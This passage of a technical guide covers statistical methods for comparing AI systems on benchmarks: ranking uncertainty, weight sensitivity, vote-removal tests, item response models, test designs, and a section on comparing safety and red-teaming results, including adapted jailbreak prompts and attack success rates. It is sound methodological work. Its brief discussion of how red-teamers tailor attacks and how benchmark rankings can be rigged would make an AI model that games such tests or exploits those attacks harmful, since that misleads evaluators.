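Across 14 benchmarks, Xu and colleagues' adjustment for luck lowered the top score by between 0.09 percentage points (WildBench, 988 tasks) and 3.86 points (LiveBench's instruction-following test, 50 tasks). The reduction exceeded one point on seven of the benchmarks. On a February 2026 snapshot of SWE-bench Verified with 173 systems, the two tied leaders fell from 79.2% to 78.3%. The third system fell from 78.8% to 78.2%, so its gap to the leaders shrank from 0.4 points to 0.1. The top score on that benchmark rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than the leaders' 0.9-point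 adjustment.

One check of the method ranked systems on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. The leader's score was off by 2.38 points on average before the adjustment and by 0.73 after it. The adjustment can remove too much. In a simulation of two systems whose true scores were ten points apart, the winner's score was inflated by less than 0.01 points, but the adjustment subtracted about 0.18. The method corrects only for luck in the choice of tasks, so contamination, unpublished variants and chance variation between runs need separate checks.

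### Rank intervals and tiers

The same draws show how secure each position is. On SWE-bench Verified, the two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of draws and the third system in 26.4%, with tied systems sharing the credit. A system's 80% rank interval is the range of places it held, excluding the best and worst tenth of its draws. This interval ran from first to sixth for the two leaders and from fifth to 21st for the systems tied at ninth.

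Xu and colleagues use the intervals to group systems into tiers. They go down the ranking and add each system to the current tier as long as at least one rank falls within every member's interval. The top tier on SWE-bench Verified had 13 systems, any of which could plausibly rank sixth. On 12 of the 14 benchmarks, the top tier had more than one system.

The size of a tier depends on the chosen confidence level. With 95% intervals, the same top tier grew from 13 systems to 24, so anyone who publishes a tier should state the level. The boundary between tiers is also somewhat arbitrary, because the last system in one tier may be nearly tied with the first in the next. A buyer choosing between two systems should use the confidence interval for their paired difference, which can distinguish them even when their rank intervals overlap.

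### Leave out a benchmark or change its weight

A ranking can depend on the mix of tasks, but resampling tasks can't show this because it keeps the mix roughly the same. In the Vals Index of November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led Gemini 4 Neon by 0.9 points. Fable still leads if you drop finance, legal or tax work, but Gemini leads by about two points if you drop coding.

The analyst can also calculate how far a weight has to move before two systems tie. If *d* is the first system's lead on each benchmark and *w* is the benchmark's weight, the tie occurs when benchmark *k* has the weight

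$$w_k^* = -\frac{\sum_{j \neq k} w_j d_j}{d_k}$$

For tax, the formula gives a weight of about 1.1, compared with the actual weight of 0.5. Someone who thinks tax work deserves a weight slightly more than twice its share of GDP should therefore rank Gemini first. If the formula gives a negative weight, no weight on that benchmark can reverse the order.

*The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) showed how often the choice of tasks decides the winner. The title refers to the idea that a method can look superior for reasons other than its quality, such as which tasks researchers have adopted as standard. The paper ranked about 55 models on every possible selection of four of the eight language tasks in SuperGLUE. The 70 selections produced six different winners and almost 60 different orders of the top three. Many of the models were variants of similar designs, so some of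 these changes were probably due to chance differences between models that were about equally good.

Dehghani and colleagues also examined Long Range Arena, which compares 11 model designs on long inputs. Removing its path-finding task swapped first and second place. Removing ListOps, a test of working through nested lists, moved the overall winner to third and a design from outside the top three to first. When they ranked the designs on each of the five tasks separately, the overall winner did not come first on any of them.

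Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, measured how sensitive a ranking is to task weights by simulating random answer keys for some of each task's questions. This leaves the expected order of the models on the task unchanged but shrinks the gaps between them, so it affects the average in the same way as lowering the task's weight. They then searched for the share of questions to randomize in each task that would change the overall ranking most. For the top 100 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, weights that differed by at most a factor of two could reverse the order of 13% of all pairs of models and move one model by about 45 places.

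The more a benchmark's task rankings differed from one another, the easier its overall ranking was to change, with a correlation of 0.96. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, since no choice of weights can change the order if every task ranks the models identically. The result therefore supports publishing separate rankings for different kinds of work when the task rankings differ, but it is a poor reason to prefer benchmarks with similar tasks.

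### A third system can reverse the order of two others

The ranking can also depend on how scores are combined. Dehghani and colleagues point out that on a set of 46 Atari games, AI agents beat human scores by orders of magnitude in a few games, which then dominate the mean. Researchers often report the median instead, which produces a different ranking of the agents.

Some leaderboards avoid the problem by counting wins. A system's average win rate is the share of its comparisons that it wins, over all tasks and all other systems in the table, so it depends on which other systems are included. Suppose A and B have these scores, and C scores five points lower than B on every task.

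| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Mean | Win rate without C | Win rate with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 70 | 60 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 60% | 60% |
| B | 75 | 65 | 55 | 60 | 65 | 64 | 40% | 70% |
| C | 70 | 60 | 50 | 55 | 60 | 59 | | 20% |

A beats B on three of five tasks, so A leads when only the two are compared. Adding C puts B first, because B beats C on all five tasks and A beats C on only three. Average rank also reverses, because A goes from 1.4 to 1.8 while B stays at 1.6. The scores of A and B haven't changed, so the mean still favours B, as it did before C was added. A developer could exploit these reversals by submitting several slightly weaker copies of its own system.

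This is an example of a general result about voting that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. Zhang and Hardt apply it to benchmarks by treating tasks as voters and models as candidates. Suppose a rule for ranking three or more models uses only their order on each task, produces a full ranking for any set of such orders, and puts one model above another if every task does. Then either a single task determines the whole ranking, or the order of two models can depend on how the tasks rank a third.

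Zhang and Hardt took 11 leaderboards that use win rates, kept the top fifth of the models, and searched for the weaker models that, if added, would most change the order of the top ones. On more than half of the leaderboards, these additions could move at least one top model by at least half the length of the shortened list. Because the search deliberately looked for the most disruptive additions, ordinary ones should change the order less.

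Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found that adding a single model can flip the ranking of the others. They ranked models on one MMLU subject, world history, by averaging each model's ranks for accuracy, speed and brevity. Adding Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15 models already ranked, moved Claude 3 Opus from third to fifth, below GPT-3.5. They found similar flips in 44 of the 57 subjects.

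One option is to decide each pair by majority, ranking A above B if it wins on more measures, so that third systems have no influence. But the results can be circular, with A above B, B above C and C above A. Gordienko and colleagues searched for such circles and found them in 51 of the 57 subjects. One condition they identified that rules circles out is that the models can be lined up so that each measure ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it on either side, as a voter might rank parties from left to right. Of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures they tested, 1,426 met this condition in every subject. An analyst can therefore check the condition first and use majority comparisons where it holds.

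Win rates can be harder to rig than averages. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many tasks a developer would have to train on to move a given model into first place. On BIG-Bench Hard, which has 24 tasks, the typical model needed 22 under win rates, 13 under the mean and 12 under the median. A win counts the same whatever its margin, so a huge score on a few leaked tasks helps less. A leaderboard that uses win rates can keep this advantage and reduce the other problem by fixing the set of opponents and admitting only one version of each system.

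As the simulated retirements on Arena showed, Bradley-Terry scores can also shift when a system leaves. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) removed the most influential of 64 systems from a set of Chatbot Arena votes, along with the 6% of votes that involved it. Of the remaining 63 systems, 28 changed rank, one of them by 10 places. But the rank correlation between the rankings before and after the removal implies that only about 1.5% of pairs changed order.

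### Remove the votes that matter most

Resampling asks what ordinary luck could do. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* *Rankings*, ask how few votes someone would have to remove to change the leader. Testing every possible set of votes would take far too long, so they use a shortcut:

1. Fit the Bradley-Terry model and pick two closely ranked systems.
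2. Estimate how much the gap between them would change without each vote, including votes that involve other systems.
3. Remove the votes that do most to keep the leader ahead.
4. Refit the model on the remaining votes and check whether the order has changed.

The last step confirms every reported flip, but the search can miss smaller sets of votes that would also change the ranking. The table shows how many removals were enough to change first place. The final column gives results from Oyarhoseini and colleagues, who extended the method to reversing or adding votes.

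| Platform and judges | Votes removed | Share | Votes reversed instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, people | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% | 3 |
| Chatbot Arena, AI | 9 of 49,938 | 0.02% | 6 |
| Vision Arena, people | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% | 25 |
| WebDev Arena, people | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% | 12 |
| Search Arena, people | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% | |
| MT-bench, AI | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% | |
| MT-bench, people | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% | 46 |

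The two votes on Chatbot Arena were losses by one version of GPT-4 to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing those votes moved that version above another version of GPT-4. Such upsets have an unusually large effect because the Bradley-Terry model gives them a very low probability.

MT-bench's ranking was the hardest to flip. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because of its 80 carefully written questions and its expert judges. The judges can't be the whole explanation, since MT-bench's ranking was still harder to flip than every arena's when an AI did the judging. MT-bench also compares only six models, which probably leaves fewer near-ties at the top. Rankings outside AI can flip after similarly small changes. In basketball, removing 17 of 109,892 games changed the top team.

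All these counts are upper limits. Oyarhoseini and colleagues used 5 removals on Chatbot Arena and 179 on WebDev Arena, while Huang and colleagues used only 2 and 18. Oyarhoseini and colleagues also applied a stricter test, in which the lower-ranked system must end up far enough ahead that the two confidence intervals don't overlap. This took 13 times as many changes on average. On Chatbot Arena, for example, swapping the systems in 22nd and 23rd place took 2 removals by the ordinary test and 19 by the stricter one.

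A small count means that the top two systems are close, but it reveals little about the rest of the ranking. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues reversed 30 Chatbot Arena votes, chosen to disturb the whole ranking as much as possible, less than 1% of pairs changed order. A real lead can also fail the test. If one system beats another by 50,500 votes to 49,500, the lead is more than three standard errors, yet removing about 1% of the votes would erase it. The count is therefore most useful for finding votes to inspect for mistakes or manipulation. Deleting votes because they are influential, without finding anything wrong with them, lets the analyst choose the winner.

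### Refit with another method

The last variation is to analyze the same data differently. The analyst can compare raw averages on shared tasks with fixed-effects and item response estimates, or compare results in percentage points with results in log-odds. If the ranking flips, it probably depends on the assumption on which the methods differ. In one study of pull requests, for instance, Codex had a higher raw merge rate than Claude Code but ranked below it once the analysis gave each repository its own baseline.

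The same check should cover scoring rules and other details of the setup. *Lifting the Benchmark Iceberg with Item-Response Theory* (Schilling-Wilhelmi, Alampara and Jablonka, 2025) found that minor implementation choices can alter model rankings. A rule for handling refusals can have an even larger effect, and one such rule dropped Claude Fable 5 from second to 94th on GPQA Diamond.

Agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all use the same results. If a developer withheld a system's failures, every method could rank that system too high.

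### When to report an order, tiers or no ranking

An analyst should state that one system is ahead of another if the confidence interval for their paired difference excludes zero, after correction for the number of pairs compared, and the order holds under every variation that fits the original claim. If the claim fixes the weights, the order doesn't have to hold under other weights, but the headline should then reflect the chosen weights, such as "first on finance and coding" instead of "the best model". The order also doesn't have to hold when hand-picked votes are removed, although the report should give the number of removals that would flip it.

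If resampling the tasks changes the order of systems within groups but not the order of the groups, the analyst should report tiers, along with the level of the intervals and the rule for forming the tiers. For the SWE-bench Verified snapshot, the analyst should report a top tier of 13 systems at the 80% level, without naming a winner. More tasks of the same kind could separate the systems in a tier, but halving the part of the top score that is due to luck takes about four times as many tasks.

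The data don't support ranking one system above another if the order depends on a choice the claim doesn't specify, if plausible values for the missing results would reverse the order, or if no chain of shared tasks or direct comparisons links the systems. More data of the same kind won't settle any of these cases.

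## Compare safety results

A safety test usually measures how often a system does something it shouldn't, such as helping with a crime. The statistics are the same as for capability tests, but the tasks are even less likely to match, because testers often change their prompts to suit each system.

### When testers adapt their prompts

Red-teaming means searching for inputs that make a system misbehave. Red-teamers learn a system's weaknesses as they go, so a system tends to look worse the longer they have worked on it.

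Suppose one team sends system A 500 prompts from a standard list and gets harmful responses to 8%. Another team spends a month adapting 500 prompts to system B and gets harmful responses to 15%. B looks almost twice as bad. The other cells of this table show what further tests might find.

| Prompts | A's harmful responses | B's harmful responses |
|---|---|---|
| Standard list | 8% (published) | 3% |
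| Adapted to B | 10% | 15% (published) |
| Adapted to A with the same effort | 30% | 5% |

Running B on the standard list reverses the order. B's rate there is 5 points lower than A's, a difference of about 3.5 standard errors even without pairing.

The standard list can't replace the other tests. B's log-odds of a harmful response are 1.74 higher on the prompts adapted to B than on the standard list. If those prompts were stronger by the same amount for A, A's rate on them would be 33%, but it is only 10%, because the testers fitted them to B. Replaying B's prompts on A therefore makes A look safer than it is. Fixed-effects and item response models also go wrong here, because they assume the prompts are stronger by the same amount for both systems. To compare the systems under pressure, testers have to put the same effort into adapting prompts to each, which gives harmful response rates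 of 30% for A and 15% for B.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many published comparisons of attack success rates fail in this way. It likens the mistake to comparing three-year survival under one medical treatment with two-year survival under another. The rates have to estimate comparable quantities and measure them validly, and a larger sample doesn't help if they fail to do either.

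Safety tests often differ in how many tries they allow per prompt. Suppose a single try gets a harmful response 5% of the time on average. If every prompt has a 5% chance on each independent try, 20 tries will succeed at least once on 64% of the prompts. But if 5% of the prompts always work and the rest never do, 20 tries will still succeed on only 5%. Converting one rate into the other therefore requires results for each prompt. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends fixing the number of tries in advance and reporting it along with the grader and the stopping rule.

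### Refusals, severe failures and thresholds

A safety test needs both harmful and harmless requests, because refusing a harmful request is a success and refusing a harmless one is a failure. *AgentSecBench* (2026), a benchmark of defences for AI agents, pairs each attacked task with a harmless version, so a defence that blocks everything stops the attacks but fails the harmless tasks. It also tests every defence against the same attack, which makes the comparison fair for that attack but doesn't cover attackers who adapt over several turns.

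Harmful responses also differ in severity. Suppose two systems get the same 1,000 prompts.

| | Mildly harmful | Severely harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 40 | 0 | 4.0% |
| System B | 10 | 2 | 1.2% |

B gave fewer harmful responses in total, but A is safer if one severe response is more than 15 times as bad as a mild one. Anyone claiming that one system is safer should state in advance how much worse they consider a severe response than a mild one. The systems differ by only two severe responses, which could easily be chance. Testing more prompts that could produce severe responses would help more than a larger general sample.

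Some decisions depend on a system's failure rate rather than its rank. Suppose a company will release a system only if it responds harmfully to fewer than 1 in 1,000 prompts of a specified kind. A system with no failures in 500 prompts hasn't been shown to meet that standard, because its true rate could be as high as 0.6% (the upper limit with 95% confidence). Showing that it does would take about 3,000 prompts without a failure. An analyst who has only ability estimates must first convert them into an expected failure rate on the specified prompts.

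For dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks, the more serious error is to underestimate the system. OpenAI notes in its writing on third-party evaluations that a standard scaffold can understate what some systems can do. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's simulated cyberattack tasks when the scaffold condensed earlier steps to keep the relevant information available. OpenAI has an interest in how others test its models, but the point is sound. Testers can rank systems using a common scaffold, but to judge whether a system has reached a capability threshold, they need the best scaffold they can find for that system.

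### What eight safety benchmarks have in common

Averaging several safety benchmarks can count one trait repeatedly and cancel out another. The item response study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues covered 192 models and 5,255 questions from eight benchmarks. Five of the benchmarks test whether models refuse harmful requests, and only OR-Bench-Hard mainly tests whether they refuse harmless ones. A system can therefore raise its average by refusing more requests of both kinds.

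The three factors group the benchmarks as follows:

- **Refusal strictness:** HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB, with OR-Bench-Hard at the opposite end. Abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89, so the second adds little to a ranking based on the first. Both correlate at about −0.7 with OR-Bench-Hard.
- **Truthfulness:** TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer. This factor is almost unrelated to refusal strictness, with a correlation of 0.01.
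- **Contextual harm:** AdvBench and Health-ORSC. This factor correlates at 0.65 with refusal strictness.

Some of these names fit poorly. For example, Do-Not-Answer falls under truthfulness but tests refusals. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only benchmarks the study graded by matching text strings, so what they share may partly be the grading method. Only 134 models had the complete scores needed for this part of the analysis.

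The team also tested how few questions would be enough. They used three quarters of the models to choose 25 questions for each factor, then predicted the remaining models' full scores from their answers to those questions. They repeated this for 20 random splits and compared the results with those from random sets of 25 questions.

| | Error, chosen questions | Error, random questions | Rank correlation, chosen | Rank correlation, random |
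|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Truthfulness | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Contextual harm | 0.065 | 0.067 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

The 75 chosen questions are less than 2% of the total. For three single benchmarks, about ten adaptively chosen questions (1% to 3% of the questions) recovered the rankings with correlations of 0.92 to 0.94. Much of the saving comes from needing few questions, since random sets did nearly as well on two of the three factors. With 50 questions, random choice matched or beat adaptive choice on five of the eight benchmarks.

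The team's online summary gives the error of the 25-question tests as about 5% of a standard deviation. That figure is hard to reconcile with the rank correlations, which suggest errors of a third of a standard deviation or more. A 25-question test can detect a large change between versions of a model, but it can't reliably rank two systems that perform almost equally well.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caution that new models will need a fresh calibration, and that reproducing a benchmark's score does not show that the benchmark predicts safety in real use. Short tests also leave out questions that every model passes, because those questions don't help rank the models. This is a particular weakness for safety, because a future model's failure on one of those questions could be the most important result in the whole test.

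Two testers can also use the saved answers to check that they had the same model. The team retested 16 online services on 500 questions, compared the answers with earlier ones, and correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models.

### One benchmark can measure two traits

The mixing can also happen inside a single benchmark. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the nonprofit research institute Ai2, fitted an item response model with several abilities to 100 AI models' results on more than 34,000 questions from ten safety benchmarks and six reasoning benchmarks. The fit didn't use the safety and reasoning labels, but its two main dimensions still matched safety and general reasoning.

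WildJailbreak, one of the safety benchmarks, has 2,000 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones that test for excessive refusal. Results on the harmful prompts mostly tracked safety, while results on the harmless ones tracked general reasoning. A single score hides this difference and would give 89% to a system that refused every prompt, so it is better to report the two parts separately.

Some benchmarks measure something other than their label suggests. Scores on BBQ, a test of social stereotyping, correlated at 0.85 with general reasoning and almost not at all with safety. WMDP tests knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computers, and it rates a model as safer when the model doesn't provide that knowledge. Its scores correlated at −0.89 with general reasoning, so a weaker model tends to look safer. The scores may fairly describe how dangerous each model is, but they are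 weak evidence of how carefully its developer trained it.

All the models in the study have downloadable weights and date from March 2025 or earlier. Ai2 warns that a different set of benchmarks could produce different dimensions, which may be why Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found three. The plain average ranked models slightly better than BenchMIRT did on questions left out of the fit, so BenchMIRT is more useful for interpreting a score than for replacing it.

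### When developers test each other's models

In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. heise online's *Jailbreak or drug lab?* points out that the two reports are not directly comparable because the companies used different tests. Within one report, however, the models faced largely the same tests.

OpenAI (2025) compared Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with four of its own models. OpenAI and Anthropic both relaxed some external safeguards on their models. OpenAI also left out tests involving developer messages, which the two companies structure differently. It did not aim for an exactly matched comparison, partly because each company knows its own models better and has different access to them.

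The prompts were also biased. In one test, OpenAI replayed conversations that human red-teamers had developed against specific OpenAI models. The Claude models did slightly better than OpenAI's o3, as OpenAI expected. Because the prompts were adapted to OpenAI's models, this result is weak evidence that the Claude models were better at following the rules under pressure.

Another test used 60 forbidden questions in about 20 variations each, and its main score averaged only the worst tenth of the results, so that many safe responses couldn't offset a few bad ones. Claude scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini. After reading many of the responses, OpenAI's researchers concluded that most of this gap came from the automated grader, which made more mistakes on Claude's subtler refusals. Grading errors matter most when real failures are rare. If two systems both respond harmfully to 2% of prompts,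 and a grader catches every case but also flags 1% of one system's safe responses and 5% of the other's, the measured rates will be about 3% and 7%.

On tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini refused fewer and made more false statements. Which did better depends on how harmful a wrong answer is compared with no answer.

In OpenAI's test of forbidden questions, o4-mini was close to o3. But in Anthropic's tests, o3 was the most robust, while o4-mini was among the models more willing to cooperate with misuse, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). Both results can be right, because a model may resist disguised requests but still go along with misuse in a longer simulated scenario.

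Governments have also tested models together. The Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes an exercise that tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, and Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea took part. Sharing a method removes some differences between testers, but translation can still change how difficult a task is.

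### How few results can be compared

Most developers don't publish results on the same safety benchmarks. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), lists which benchmarks the developers of seven leading models had reported. For nine benchmarks of safety and responsible AI, the developers had reported results for only 5 of the 63 combinations of model and benchmark (8%), compared with 36 of 63 (57%) for nine capability benchmarks.

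Only GPT-5.2 has a result on StrongREJECT, which tests whether models refuse forbidden requests, and only Claude Opus 4.5 has results on more than two of the nine safety benchmarks. At most one pair of models can therefore share a safety benchmark. That is far too few to link all seven models, so no statistical model could rank them from this table. Newer models have since replaced many of those listed. Stanford HAI notes that developers run internal safety tests but rarely disclose the results in a form that outsiders can compare, so the gaps in the table don't mean that developers skip safety testing.

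Much of that internal evidence would be hard to compare even if developers published it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial auditing. Another developer could run the fixed tests on its own models if it had the prompts. But monitoring results depend on what a company's users ask for, and auditors adapt to the system they examine.

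More joint work may follow. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported that the two companies had come close to an agreement. That month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* described plans for a safety standards body that the three companies hoped to launch by early 2027.

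## Plan evaluations whose results can be compared

Most statistical corrections compensate for a lack of coordination between tests. Testers who plan ahead can avoid much of the need for them, even if they can't afford to run every system on every task.

### Anchor tasks

Exam boards write new questions every year, but a mark from 2026 should mean the same as a mark from 2025. Psychometricians use test equating to convert marks from one version's scale to another's. A common method is to put some of the same questions, called anchors, in both versions. If the 2026 pupils do better on the anchors, they are probably stronger, and any remaining difference in marks comes from the difficulty of the other questions.

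The same method works for AI systems. Suppose a tester runs older systems on one test and newer systems on another, with five anchor tasks in both, and fits a separate Rasch model to each test's results. Each model's scale has an arbitrary zero point, and the anchor tasks show how far apart the two zeros are.

| Anchor task | Difficulty on old scale | Difficulty on new scale | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
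| 1 | −1.0 | −2.1 | 1.1 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −1.4 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1.2 | −1.8 | 3.0 |

Based on the first four anchors, adding 1.0 to the new systems' abilities puts them on the old scale. Task 5 has become much easier relative to the others, perhaps because it leaked into training data. Averaging all five differences would give 1.4 and overrate every new system by 0.4. That is enough to raise a predicted success rate from 50% to 60%. The tester should drop task 5 or use the median difference, which is 1.0.

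Anchors can drift like this at any time, so the tester has to repeat the check in every round. The check can't detect a leak that affects all the anchors equally, because the new systems would then simply look stronger.

Anchors therefore need to stay secret, which is difficult because testing a closed model usually means sending the tasks to its developer's servers. For this reason, the ARC Prize Foundation did not test Claude Fable 5. A tester can limit the damage from leaks by replacing, say, a quarter of the anchors each round and using the rest to link the rounds.

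Anchors should also cover a wide range of difficulty. An anchor that every new system solves shows only that they are all fairly strong. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) describes a bank of anchor tasks that grows when a model's ability falls outside the range its tasks cover. A search program looks for new tasks that the model solves about half the time, and results from a reference panel of other models place those tasks on the existing scale.

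Some tasks make poor anchors because they favour one model family. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) examined pairs of models from different families that scored within one percentage point of each other. They rescored the models on the half of each benchmark where equally able models from different families differed least. On four of the five benchmarks, 31% to 47% of the pairs changed order, compared with 11% to 25% for a typical random half with the same mix of topics and difficulty. The fifth benchmark showed no such excess. The size of the effect is uncertain, because another way of adjusting for ability cut the excess on MMLU from 24 percentage points to 9. Anchors that favour a family would distort every comparison that relies on them, although Zheng and Yang studied scoring rather than linking.

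Systems can serve as anchors too. Li and colleagues note that it is rarely feasible for every pupil to answer every question, but a model with downloadable weights can be run on any number of tests without earlier ones affecting its results. A tester could keep a few such models and run them on each new set of tasks. The models need to be strong enough to solve some of the new tasks, because if they all score zero on a set, their scores can't link it to the other sets.

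### Assign tasks at random

If a system can attempt only 150 of 350 tasks, the tester should draw the 150 at random. The results on the other 200 are then missing completely at random. Drawing separately within each type of task also gives every system the same mix of task types.

The tester has to keep every task drawn. If a task crashes or the system refuses it, replacing it with another from the list reintroduces selection, because crashes and refusals may be more common on hard tasks.

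Random assignment would also help a company that wants to compare two coding agents on its own work. If the company assigns each bug by coin toss, neither agent gets systematically easier bugs, even in ways that nobody recorded. But the company needs many bugs. With 200 per agent and success rates around 60%, the standard error of the difference is about 5 percentage points. Giving both agents every bug would make the comparison more precise but double the number of runs.

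### Seven systems and seven blocks of tasks

A tester who wants results on all 350 tasks can divide them at random into seven blocks of 50 and give each system three blocks.

| System | Blocks |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, D |
| 2 | B, C, E |
| 3 | C, D, F |
| 4 | D, E, G |
| 5 | A, E, F |
| 6 | B, F, G |
| 7 | A, C, G |

Each block goes to three systems, and any two systems share exactly one block. Statisticians call this a balanced incomplete block design. It is incomplete because no system gets every block, and balanced because every pair of systems shares the same number of blocks. The score table is connected and stays connected if any one system drops out.

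The layout needs 1,050 runs instead of 2,450, a saving of 57%. The price is a larger standard error. With *v* systems, *k* systems per block, λ blocks shared by each pair and *n* tasks per block, the standard error of the difference between two systems in the fixed-effects model is

$$\text{SE} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2k}{\lambda v n}}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the error in a single score. If all seven systems ran all seven blocks, the standard error would be σ√(2/(7*n*)), so the layout increases it by a factor of √3, or 1.73. The table shows the results for a σ of 29 percentage points, which matches the earlier example of systems C and D.

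| Design | Runs | Standard error of a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Every system runs all 350 tasks | 2,450 | 2.2 points |
| Three blocks each, in the layout above | 1,050 | 3.8 points |
| The same layout, using only the block that a pair shares | 1,050 | 5.9 points |
| The same 150 random tasks for every system | 1,050 | 3.4 points |

With the block design, a lead of 10 points would still be clear, but a lead of 5 points would not. The simpler plan in the last row, which gives all seven systems the same random tasks, does slightly better for the same money. A tester who only wants to rank these systems should use it. The block design is for testers who also want to learn about the tasks, for example to find faulty ones or build a bank of tasks with known difficulties. Three results per task give only a rough estimate of difficulty, so the bank would need several rounds of testing.

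Perfectly balanced layouts exist only for certain numbers of systems and blocks. One such layout has 13 systems and 13 blocks, with each system tested on four blocks. It needs 31% of the runs required to test every system on every block, but it doubles the standard error. For other numbers, a layout in which each pair of systems shares nearly the same number of blocks is usually good enough.

### Choose each task from the answers so far

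Adaptive testing saves runs by skipping tasks whose outcome is almost certain. In the two-parameter item response model, the information that a task provides about a system's ability is

$$I = a^2\,p\,(1-p)$$

where *a* is the task's discrimination and *p* is the system's chance of success. The standard error of the ability is about one divided by the square root of the total information. With a discrimination of 1, reaching a standard error of 0.3 takes about 45 tasks that the system has a 50% chance of solving, but about 124 tasks that it has a 90% chance of solving. The program therefore estimates the ability, picks the most informative remaining task, runs it, updates the estimate and repeats.

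An early method for shortening tests was to choose the questions in advance. In *tinyBenchmarks*, Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) estimated item response parameters for MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions, sorted the questions into 100 groups with similar parameters, and kept one from each. They then estimated a new model's full score from its answers to those 100 questions and predictions for the rest, with an average error of about 2 percentage points.

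*Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) addresses the harder problem of predicting a model's scores on tests it has not taken. The paper introduces WILD, a dataset of 65 models' answers to 109,564 questions from 163 test sets (which it calls "tasks"). In each trial, the researchers fitted an item response model with several abilities to the answers of 55 models. For each of the other ten models, the program chose the questions that would most improve its predictions. After 16 questions, it predicted scores on 112 held-out test sets with an average error of under 7 percentage points.

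Questions also differ greatly in cost. A question from a difficult set about faulty tables cost 60 times as much to run on GPT-4o as one about world religions. When the program divided each question's expected information by its expected length in tokens (the units of text that models process), it needed only 22,000 tokens to reach a 7-point error, down from 141,000. Picking the cheapest questions worked much less well.

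An error of nearly 7 points is acceptable for a first look at a new model but far too large for ranking the top models. Adding questions reduced the error only slowly, and it was still between 5 and 6 points after 128 questions. Some of the error was unavoidable, because each held-out score came from a limited number of questions. The main analysis also left out reasoning models, and most of the questions were short with clear answers, so the result may not apply to agents that work for hours.

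### Why a test tuned on older models can fail

Krumdick and colleagues split their models at random, so the ten test models were much like the other 55, but a new model is often stronger than any model in the data. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) measured how much this affects 11 prediction methods on 19 benchmarks. Each method saw a model's answers to 50 questions and predicted its score on the full benchmark. In one test, the new models resembled the old ones. In the other, the methods used data from the weaker half of the models to predict the scores of the strongest 30%. The table gives average errors in percentage points.

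| Method | Similar models | Stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Average score on 50 random questions | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| The most accurate method for similar models | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| The tinyBenchmarks method | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Prediction corrected with a random sample | 3.3 | 4.0 |

The method in the second row learns how answers to the chosen questions relate to full scores. If every old model scored below 60%, it has no examples of the answers that go with a score of 85%. Questions that no old model solved are also a problem, because the data can't show which ones a stronger model will solve first.

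The random sample avoids the problem because it uses no old models. The last method keeps this advantage by using predictions only as an adjustment. Suppose it predicts that a model will solve 61% of 50 random questions and 62% of a very large number of others. If the model actually solves 70% of the 50, the corrected estimate is about 70 + (62 − 61), or 71%. Running more random questions also works, and 200 of them brought the error for stronger models down to 2.0 points.

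Maia Polo and colleagues warned that a rapid rise in capability could cause such errors, and recommended updating the questions with data from newer models. Their method still worked on the most recent models in their data, but some of those were only weeks newer than the models used to choose the questions. *Scales++* (2025) selects questions by the mental skills they demand instead of by which models failed them. It predicted scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard to within 3.2 points on average using 0.25% of the questions. This reduces the dependence on old models, though a random sample of questions is still a sensible check.

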